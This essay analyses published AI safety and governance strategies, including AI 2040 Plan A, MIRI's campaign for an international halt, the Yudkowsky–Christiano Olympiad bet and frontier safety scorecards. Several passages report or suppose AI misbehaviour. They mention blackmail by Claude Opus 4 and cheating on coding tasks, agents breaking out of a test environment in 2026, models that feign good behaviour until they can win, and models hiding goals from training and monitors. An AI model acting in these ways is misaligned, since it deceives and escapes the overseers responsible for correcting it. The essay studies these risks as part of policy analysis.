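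Company leaders have moved further toward slowing development than *AI 2040 Plan A* predicted. It said the leading companies would strongly oppose the plan and find high-minded reasons to keep racing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed giving the government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.

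This counts slightly against the authors' prediction but doesn't refute it, because Amodei opposes a general pause and none of these leaders has offered to publish their company's algorithms. A three-month wait is also a very small step towards a ten-year delay. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November proposals as "regulatory capture", so even modest proposals have opponents close to the president. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's September warning seriously but worries that it could become an excuse for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

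### Can the politics simply be assumed?

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He is right that the scenario doesn't test American politics. The authors reply that a positive vision has to assume somebody makes good decisions, and thezvi adds that the pandemic made trillions of dollars in cash payments possible within months. That example shows that politics can change very fast in a crisis, but not that a crisis over AI would produce this particular deal.

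A reader of the announcement asked why the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies. Voters already dislike those companies, and a candidate could outdo every rival by promising a takeover. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. This omission is serious because Plan A relies on dozens of private companies catching up with the leaders.

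Others doubt that China would sign. Alexander argues that an enforced tie should appeal to a country losing the race. One critic discussed by thezvi thinks China might accept equality in AI but would never formally accept American superiority, while another expects America to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal is possible. thezvi replies that many agreements look impossible until the stakes rise and somebody signs one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that real agreements narrow what the parties can fight over, whereas this one might only give two powers a better-informed way to use force on each other.

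Other critics think the plan is too permissive. Mitchell Porter, commenting on thezvi's post, expects millions of AI systems with the abilities of top experts to lead to superintelligence within a few years, whatever the regulations. The plan's defenders reply that inspectors would watch all legal research, and that an illegal project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. This reply addresses secret projects better than it addresses Porter's main fear, that people would lose control of the AI systems the plan permits.

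### Why not just stop?

Many of these critics would prefer to halt the training of more capable AI. The scenario includes this option as "Plan S", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text for a delay that could last decades. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the companies carry on roughly as they have, and thought that closely monitoring their research would barely reduce it. Kokotajlo's team replied that Plan S is a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

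The authors lean towards Plan A because they think even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that racing would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes their rule for choosing, which is to prefer a halt if the deal looks stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety, and Plan A if the deal looks unstable and more capable AI would be helpful and safe.

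Past arms control agreements give very little guidance on how long a deal would last. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted about thirty years, until the last one expired in February 2026 without a successor, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two. On the first precedent, a deal signed in 2029 would last until about 2059, which would leave plenty of time for a halt. On the second, it would end in 2031, which would ruin both plans.

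Unlike a halt, Plan A also calls for building many more data centres, which would make any later race faster. To address this, it would put each country's new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that the owner would destroy the chips if the deal collapsed. Plan A argues that building is worthwhile only if moving quickly has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. It also puts the chance of the deal collapsing at around a half, so the reliability of that threat matters a great deal, but nobody can test it properly before it is needed.

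One commenter suggested a compromise that would keep much of Plan A but restrict the supply of chips instead of building data centres, which in many cases might gain 15 to 30 years. The choice between these versions depends on evidence from the first years of any deal, such as how often inspectors find undeclared chips and whether both governments keep admitting inspectors. AI 2040 Plan A could specify now how many clean inspections would be enough to stop raising the ceiling and switch to a halt.

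## MIRI's campaign for an international halt: can a pessimistic strategy be tested early?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wants governments to go much further than the managed slowdown in *AI 2040*. It worked mainly on technical alignment until 2023, when it shifted its focus to policy and public persuasion. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late.

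The strategy depends on two claims. One is that a halt is necessary, because smarter-than-human AI built with anything like today's methods would destroy humanity. The other is that a halt is attainable, because governments will agree to one if they understand the danger. Someone could reasonably accept either claim and reject the other, and the two claims need different tests.

### From persuasion to a treaty

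MIRI addresses policymakers, their advisers and the general public. Several people urged it to be more diplomatic, but it chose to be blunt, partly because other organisations were already bargaining for modest measures. It holds that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. It also makes a smaller request, which is to prepare an "off switch", the controls governments would need if they ever decided to halt dangerous AI development.

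The plan listed a new website, a short book and a detailed online reference, but gave no dates for them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, with accompanying online resources. Finishing these projects is almost no evidence that they will influence governments, and MIRI admits that it finds it hard to measure how effective its various media channels are.

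Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They ask what preconditions would make each one viable. The table lists some of these preconditions and the paper's risk ratings.

| Scenario | Some of what it depends on | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
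| Off switch, then a halt | Agreement about the danger; the ability to monitor chips | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | A lasting American lead; avoiding war; avoiding misaligned AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | Governments staying out, which the paper doesn't expect to last | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Countries being able to see and disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

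The ratings in the table are MIRI's own judgements, and the halt looks best partly because they don't account for how likely governments are to bring each scenario about. The preconditions are more useful for finding signposts. For example, countries can threaten to sabotage each other's training only while it requires thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide.

MIRI's proposal also depends on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the US and China ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that advances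 in AI could weaken it.

That concession suggests a milestone. Suppose that by the end of 2027 somebody uses fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train a model that matches the best models of 2026 at AI research. Limits on the size of training runs would then do little to hold back the systems MIRI fears, so the agreement would have to rely mainly on its restrictions on research, which are probably much harder to verify.

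The proposal also builds up to the full agreement in stages. Stages help test a plan if each has a deadline, because a government that won't take the easiest step is unlikely to take the hardest.

### Does the theory predict anything before the catastrophe?

Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of the MIRI papers) complained in a comment on the communications strategy that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before AI kills everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) developed this complaint into a critique of the book, arguing that a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". Their AI company, Mechanize, would presumably suffer from a halt, but that doesn't refute the argument.

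Yudkowsky gives the fullest reply in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. The scheme's spokesperson says experience shows it is sound, because everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. But a swindler would also pay early investors to attract larger sums, so the payments are very weak evidence that the scheme is honest.

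Yudkowsky then sketches how AI might develop in a similar way. Early models are too simple to plot against anyone. Somewhat smarter ones talk openly about bad goals, and companies train them to stop. Later models display the behaviour developers want to see, until the models calculate that they can win. If this is right, people can learn very little about the last stage from good behaviour at the early ones. Yudkowsky also points out that being easy to refute is only one virtue in a belief. The theory that a coin always lands heads is easier to refute than the theory that it is fair, but that is no reason to assume every coin is biased.

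He is right that a polite chatbot is weak evidence about superintelligence, but other early observations might still be strong evidence. One commenter on MIRI's strategy noted that people who can predict an outcome can usually predict something about what happens on the way to it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

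MIRI's defenders often reply that a beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can be certain that it will win. But that certainty comes from a long record of games, which nobody has for superintelligence.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo defended MIRI with a better argument, that if the pessimists and their critics predict the same things until it is too late, the critics' theory is just as untested. Calling MIRI's view unfalsifiable is therefore no reason to believe that AI will be safe. But the two sides do make different predictions on some questions.

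### Observations that MIRI's view makes less likely

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and what an AI ends up wanting. The Mechanize critique says nearly the opposite, that a model's behaviour can be predicted well from its objective and training data. An institute could test this by showing researchers everything about how a model was trained, without letting them use it, and asking them to predict what it will do in 100 unfamiliar situations. Some of these would give the model much more power than it normally has. The researchers would succeed if they got 90 right, and would repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

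Suppose success over three generations is 20% likely if MIRI is right that a halt is necessary and 60% likely if it is wrong. Success would then lower an observer's confidence in MIRI from 50% to 25%, and failure would raise it to 67%. Yudkowsky might object that no experiment can reproduce the moment when an AI knows it can win, and that success is 50% likely even if MIRI is right. In that case success would lower confidence only to 45%. The objection is reasonable, but he would have to make it before the results came in.

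The book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating on coding tasks and an incident of blackmail by Claude Opus 4. Yudkowsky and Soares say these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, their absence would have counted against the theory. Suppose such behaviour was 95% likely if MIRI is right and 75% likely if it is wrong. Seeing it raises confidence in the theory only from 50% to 56%, but years without it would have lowered confidence to 17%. Early evidence could therefore have weakened the theory much more than it strengthened it.

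Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are recognisably human, and that this counts against the claim that AI has alien motives. They also say that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. But a theory that predicts this is falsifiable, so their more consistent complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever evidence seems to go against it, much as Popper said Adler did with his.

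The incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, fit Yudkowsky's account fairly well. They also fit the critics' account, in which developers find problems in moderately powerful systems and fix them. A better test is whether the fixes last. Developers could record every serious kind of misbehaviour they believe they have fixed, and an outside evaluator could use secret tests to check for each kind in the next two generations of models. If nearly all the fixes held as models became more capable, MIRI's view would look considerably weaker.

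### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, spent hours looking for an early disagreement they could bet on. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable and to speed up its own development well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought the system that ends the world might be a strange prototype with no very profitable predecessor. Christiano objected that this view predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand".

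They considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano expected it to grow smoothly, but Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or advanced sharply within two. They also discussed whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a year before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world ended, while Christiano could win it at any time before then.

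That November they found a usable question, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, who attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which he later treated as exactly 16%. He also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind.

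In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A prediction market on the bet resolved to "yes" that December, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

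Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice Christiano's probability, so the likelihood ratio is two in his favour, or one "bit" in the terms of the bet. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. The table shows the effect on an observer who thought one of the two men had the better model of AI progress.

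| Confidence in Yudkowsky before | After a gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

These are upper limits. Yudkowsky put the odds of a gold medal at about five to one against, so he won only because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's. A commenter who put the chance at 30% beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter argued that neither man had put enough effort into the forecast to justify doubling anyone's credibility, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

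The medal also depended on which problems were on the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had given less than a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that, so the models' failure to solve the hardest problem in 2025 doesn't show that Christiano forecast better than he did.

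People argued over the wording even though the numbers were clear. In the comments on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano ruled that developers had to build the system before the contest. The bet still had a major advantage over most milestones in published strategies because the person who lost confirmed the result.

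Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on deeper questions about intelligence. The bet has even less bearing on whether a halt is necessary. If a gold medal was 12% likely in a world that needs a halt and 10% likely in one that doesn't, seeing one should raise an observer's confidence that a halt is necessary from 50% to about 55%.

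Another part of the 2021 conversation has turned out better for Christiano. He imagined AI companies competing in an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research and development and probably had trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Revenues are still far below that level, but investment has since accelerated towards a trillion dollars a year. Neither man gave a probability, so we can't tell how much credit Christiano deserves, but the bet alone gives a lopsided impression of who was right.

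### Is a halt attainable?

MIRI's political expectations are harder to test than its technical ones because they have almost no dates or numbers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard". By September 2025 he was a little more open to being surprised. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), he says that someone has to describe what is happening "and then see how the world responds", but he doesn't specify what response would count as success. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, calls early conversations with officials in Washington "promising", a word vague enough to fit almost any outcome except a refusal.

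In autumn 2026, the American public's views on AI were much closer to MIRI's than most politicians' views were. An October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

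This concern may not run very deep. The survey that the AI Futures Project used to grade *AI 2027* showed no rise by August in the share of Americans who consider technology the country's top problem. People can also tell a pollster that AI is advancing too fast without wanting a treaty that bans further advances. A reader who gives an international halt by 2035 a 5% chance should raise that only to about 6% after seeing a poll like AP-NORC's, if such a result was 95% likely in a world heading for a halt and 75% likely otherwise. A treaty would also need support well beyond America. A 32-country Ipsos survey found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and less nervous about AI than people in Europe and North America.

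The November midterm elections point in a similar direction. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale, they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

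The new Congress could test MIRI's claim that legislators will strictly limit frontier AI if and only if they accept that AI would kill everyone. If Congress passes strict limits because voters are angry about jobs, and not because legislators accept the danger, the "only if" will look wrong. If many legislators come to accept the danger and still vote for weak compromises, the "if" will look wrong. MIRI would need to say beforehand how strict a law has to be, since its supporters could otherwise dismiss any law as too weak to count.

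MIRI could test sooner whether its bluntness works. A polling firm could randomly assign several hundred congressional staff to read either MIRI's full message or a more moderate one, then ask them a month later whether they would support preparing an off switch. If the moderate message won clearly more support, MIRI would have a good reason to change its tone.

The summer's incidents also tested whether a visible incident would be enough to prompt a halt. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that favours a halt, notes that many people are waiting for more evidence before they support one. The book's website advises against waiting. Its page *Will there be warning shots?* argues that superintelligence won't give any, so an earlier disaster would almost certainly involve much weaker AI. The 2026 incidents were a warning from weaker AI, and by December they had led to investigations,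 voluntary commitments and calls to slow down, but no government had proposed a halt. This is some evidence that a visible incident won't be enough, though few people were hurt and a worse one might have a different effect.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A campaigner who predicts a treaty may affect its chances. Politicians like to join causes that seem to be winning, so if MIRI announced that 50 members of Congress would support a halt by the end of 2027, some might support it because they expected others to. A pessimistic prediction can also be self-fulfilling. When an influential person says that humanity won't even try, people who might have tried may do something else. MIRI says that many staff at more cautious organisations agree with it in private but use milder language in public, so each of them may underestimate how many others agree.

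A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. A confident forecast of a halt might persuade AI companies to spend more on lobbying, or lead supporters to relax. MIRI's central warning is meant to have this effect, since its purpose is to stop anyone from building the superintelligence it describes. If the campaign succeeds, nobody will find out whether superintelligence would have killed everyone. If it fails and someone builds superintelligence with current methods, the only outcome anyone could observe is survival, which would show that MIRI was wrong.

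These effects are probably largest when a few people decide the outcome and they listen to the forecaster. A prediction about the next AP-NORC poll would hardly change the poll's result, but a prediction about one undecided senator might change that senator's vote. Campaigners also have a reason to publish hopeful targets whatever they believe, so those targets are poor evidence of what they expect.

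MIRI could keep its targets public and give its real forecasts to an outside institute to publish only after the deadline. One sealed forecast might give the probability that at least 20 members of Congress will sponsor an off-switch bill by the end of 2027. It should also record what MIRI will do if fewer do, such as moving money from public persuasion to the earliest stage of its proposed agreement. A forecaster outside the campaign could give a probability for the same outcome, which would show whether MIRI understands politics better than people who don't share its views.

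## How often published AI strategies state milestones that could count against them

Many AI strategies besides MIRI's contain almost no dates, but nobody appears to have counted how many published strategies state falsifiable milestones. People have compared AI companies' safety documents in other ways. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), for example, describes which dangerous capabilities each company watches for and who reviews the results. Two larger projects also give scores.

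### What the scorecards found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework, a document like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

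The scores for measurable thresholds are the most relevant here. A framework needs one threshold for when a model is too dangerous for its current safeguards, and another for when the safeguards are strong enough. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the danger. Most used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. No company scored above 10% for putting numbers on its safeguards against misuse, since none published anything like a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI showed that numbers are possible by setting one of its danger thresholds at a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

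Two less prominent results are more relevant to strategy. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company that affect the risk, such as what attackers can do. Ten also scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions behind their protection against losing control of AI. Google DeepMind acknowledged that such assumptions exist but didn't state them for particular measures.

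Some companies published specific thresholds and later removed them. Google DeepMind's framework gave AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version compares the pace only with "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them, and the final framework that August left them out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them, but outsiders can't rule that out unless xAI explains the change.

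The scores are judgement calls about what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from whistleblowing to military use. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the table of grades, no company got better than a D+ for preparing for extreme risks. Four companies had no safety framework, and thresholds in the existing frameworks are "rarely quantitative", as in earlier editions. The index also criticises the companies that have recently said they could support a pause in AI development, because their proposals don't define what would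 trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The index's experts graded the frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so their grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's results. Another of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so the overall grades partly measure agreement with that policy.

### A risk threshold is not a test of a strategy

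Both projects measure how clearly a company says when it will add protection. This is related to falsifiability, but a company could score very well and still have a strategy that no result could count against. Suppose a company promises that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, an outside tester finds that 3% do, and the company adds filters and carries on. Nobody has learned whether the strategy is sound unless the company said beforehand that such a failure would count against a particular assumption, such as its ability to release a dangerous model safely.

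*AI 2027* contains many more dated predictions than the companies' frameworks do, yet it would score close to zero on SaferAI's criteria. This is because governance makes up a quarter of the score, and a group of forecasters has no board risk committee or emergency drills.

The scorecards are therefore only indirect evidence about milestones. Still, a company that won't quantify the dangers it tests every new model for probably won't quantify the assumptions behind its whole strategy.

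### Twelve strategies side by side

A direct comparison requires reading the strategies with different questions in mind. Four more are worth adding to the ones described so far.

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) lists what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to accomplish for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic but wrote the piece as a personal view. The goals are tied to the capabilities of the company's models rather than to dates. For instance, before its models become broadly superhuman, the company must have "fully, perfectly" solved either alignment or a problem almost as hard. The last stage has no goals because Bowman hopes the company will have made its most important decisions by then.

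Bowman also proposes a good test for safety policies, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses many of these fears. Under this test, if a sceptic had to carry out the policy at another company, any failure should at least be very visible. Few of the goals in *The Checklist* would pass. For example, nobody could visibly fail at "largely solving" the training of early human-level AI to behave as intended, because there is no agreement on what "largely" requires.

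Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach. Their extended abstract does something that few strategies do, which is to list background assumptions and explain what follows from each:

- AI will not necessarily stop at human ability, so people will need AI to help them supervise it.
- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so protections must be quick to put in place.
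- Automated research could speed progress up enormously, so AI may have to do some of the safety work.
- General capabilities will not jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power, so researchers can test the approach as they go and "detect any flawed assumptions".

This is about half of RAND's method, but it lacks signposts. The last assumption needs one most, because if it fails, tests on today's models may reveal little about the next ones. DeepMind doesn't say how large a jump would contradict the assumption. The assumption also allows any rate of progress over calendar time, so even a doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic wouldn't count against it. DeepMind could fix this by publishing, before it tests each new model, the range in which it expects ten scores to fall given the resources used in training. If three or more scores were above the range, DeepMind would stop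 relying on the assumption until it could explain why.

The other two strategies are for governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries can deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it, and that the major AI powers are already in this position. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and others, would have governments stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while they create the institutions to manage it.

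OpenAI's two sets of goals count as separate entries in the table. The sample is hand-picked, so it can't support an estimate for the whole field. Another reader could reasonably code several cells differently.

| Strategy | Dated observables | Can outsiders resolve them? | World, or author's own output? | Stated consequence of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 plan to buy time | Almost none; METR hoped for proven policies "at some point" | No | Both | None |
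| *AI 2027* | Many | Mostly, but hardly at all on alignment | World | Move the dates, by a rule published later |
| *Situational Awareness* | Several, such as "some form of government AGI project" by 2027/28 | Some | World | None |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2027 | Partly; success meant convincing other researchers | Own output | Tell the public and rethink |
| OpenAI, automated research | September 2026 and March 2028 | No; OpenAI judges what will "meaningfully accelerate" its staff | Own output | None |
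| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap | Many, to the day | Partly, from the company's own archive | Nearly all own output | Record the change and the reasons |
| *AI 2040 Plan A* | Dates in a story that is "primarily a recommendation" | A few, such as the share of chips that governments can trace | World | None for the plan; some rules for companies |
| MIRI's campaign for a halt | None; "see how the world responds" | No | World | None |
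| *The Checklist* | None; goals follow capability levels | Rarely | Own output | None; "Nothing here is a firm commitment" |
| Google DeepMind (Shah and colleagues) | Powerful AI "plausible" by 2030 | No | World | None in the extended abstract |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None | Hardly; countries hide sabotage | World | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years | Only from the final outcome | World | None |

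### Who states what

Five of the 12 strategies give dated intermediate results as real forecasts or goals: *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, and the three from OpenAI and Anthropic. Forecasters mostly predict things they don't control, such as revenue or benchmark scores, while companies mostly make promises about things within their control. People who want governments to act give the fewest usable dates, although their plans depend most on other people's decisions.

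Authors seem to set dates where a miss would hurt them least. A forecaster who is wrong about revenue loses some credibility and can move the date. A company that promises an internal report can nearly always write one. But if a campaigner predicts a treaty by 2028 and there isn't one, opponents can point to the failure and supporters may be discouraged.

The last column, which records what a group would do if its approach failed, has the fewest entries. Only Superalignment came with a promise about this, and that came from an interview with Jan Leike. It is also the only strategy with something useful in every column, but OpenAI disbanded the team about three years before its deadline. Of the others, *AI 2027* comes closest, but its rule changes only the timing. Google DeepMind and MIRI disagree widely about AI safety and both leave the column blank, so neither optimism nor pessimism explains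 the missing entries.

An empty last column is somewhat odd, because stating a consequence takes only a sentence. But an author who writes that sentence has more to lose from bad news.

A strategy can fill more of its row in the table without being better tested. For example, *AI 2027* has dozens of checkable details, but very few test its claim that AI systems will come to deceive their developers.

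### Secrecy, reputation and fast change

Some authors worry that a precise plan would help the people it is meant to stop. For example, if governments publish the size of the smallest training run they can detect, smugglers will know to stay below it. This kind of concern is one reason Anthropic withholds parts of its Roadmap.

Secrecy is a sensible concern, but it probably explains few of the omissions. If it were the main obstacle, companies would be vaguest about how they protect their models from theft. But Stelling and colleagues found that the best score for describing security measures was 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. Amazon described its security arrangements over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. An author can usually publish the test and keep the method private. If even the test is sensitive, the author can publish a cryptographic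 hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text, and reveal the text after the deadline.

Concern for reputation is a more plausible explanation for the vagueness. Bowman warns that a much too strict safety policy could trigger a clearly unwarranted pause, which would be very costly for Anthropic and damage its credibility. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by committing to less.

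This is a good argument against promising to pause at a badly chosen threshold, but a much weaker one against milestones in general, because whoever sets a milestone also chooses the consequence of missing it, which could be as mild as inviting an outside review. Bowman also points out that overly vague commitments build less trust. Anthropic's critics in February 2026 were angry mainly because it had withdrawn a promise they thought was binding. A company can avoid that complaint by labelling its predictions as predictions.

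Authors who publish numbers expose themselves to bad press. When the *AI 2027* team moved its dates, newspapers reported that the team had postponed the disaster. Strategists who never give dates avoid such coverage. Funders and journalists could reduce this advantage by asking them why they have no milestones.

Another common reason for not stating such milestones is that AI changes too quickly. Shah and colleagues call their approach "exploratory" and expect it to evolve. Bowman fears that a company that commits to details too early will misjudge which work is important and end up with "needless costly busywork".

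Fast change is a good reason not to commit to particular methods, since nobody can know in 2026 which auditing technique a company will want in 2028. But the company can already say what any technique would have to achieve, such as finding 16 of 20 hidden goals, and it can set deadlines six months ahead instead of two years. Fast change also makes early warning more valuable, because a plan that can fail within months needs checks more often than once a year. And fast change can't explain why DeepMind removed its example of twice the 2020–2024 rate, because that baseline is in the past and can't go out of date. Perhaps DeepMind decided that twice was the wrong level, but then it could have published a better one.

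A more serious reason for not stating milestones is that researchers can't set a pass mark for alignment if nobody can measure it. Anthropic's alignment researchers write on their blog that people probably won't understand alignment well enough in time, and that it is "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded", though they don't offer this as an excuse.

An author who believes a company won't know whether its models are aligned should say so prominently, because it affects everything else in the strategy. Such a company can't use its models' alignment as a reason to keep going, but it can still set a milestone for its tests. For example, it could predict that by the end of 2027 it will be able to use them to distinguish models with planted flaws from models without them at least nine times in ten, and promise to treat every model as untrustworthy if it misses that target.

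### Playbooks, plans and fallbacks

Some people who work on AI risk would say they don't have a plan and don't need one. They prefer a playbook, a set of actions that each improve the odds a little, even if the others fail. Someone who thinks the world already has a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe may see no need for a plan in which every step has to succeed.

A single missed milestone can't refute a whole playbook, and shouldn't. But the point of having several plays is to do more of whatever is working, which requires a way to find out what works. Each play also rests on its own assumption. Better security at AI companies helps only if thieves would otherwise succeed and the security stops them. Voluntary standards help only if companies still follow them when doing so becomes expensive. The promises to pause were a play of this kind, and planners could have tested them long before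 2026. A playbook therefore needs a small milestone for each play, but not one for the whole.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, thinks a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" and doesn't count a list of goals as one. It calls most AI safety plans "pretty bad", often because they are utopian or vague. Its four essential criteria are that the actions are sufficient for a good outcome, the plan consists of actions and not just events, people could plausibly carry it out, and it covers every period and country that matters. BlueDot considers it desirable, but not essential, to be able to tell early whether the plan is working.

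That ranking seems wrong for AI. A writer can make a plan sufficient and complete on paper by assuming that enough people will cooperate. Whether they will is mostly guesswork until somebody tries the first steps, so judging feasibility depends heavily on early feedback, which BlueDot treats as optional. Plan A is one of the most complete plans published, but it doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

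*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests a different improvement, which is for companies to publish plans with fallbacks, so that a second action still works if the first one's assumption is false, and a third still works if both assumptions are false. It describes Google DeepMind's plan as the best from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions the plan needs and argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. If the conditions were independent and each 90% likely, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. With three independent routes that each had a 50% chance, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time.

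In practice, routes are rarely independent. DeepMind has a partial fallback because it plans both to train its models to be aligned and to monitor them in case they aren't. But a model clever enough to hide bad goals during training might well evade the monitor too, so if training fails, monitoring is more likely to fail as well.

Fallbacks also make milestones more necessary. If a plan has only one route, the people following it will probably carry on whatever the evidence shows, because they have no alternative. When there are several routes, someone has to decide when to move staff and money from one to the next, and a date and a threshold would settle that in advance. Without them, they can respond to every failure by saying that other routes remain, until it is too late to take one. For instance, DeepMind could decide now that if its monitors miss more than one in 20 planted acts of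 sabotage in 2027, it will restrict what its most capable models can do inside the company until the monitors improve.
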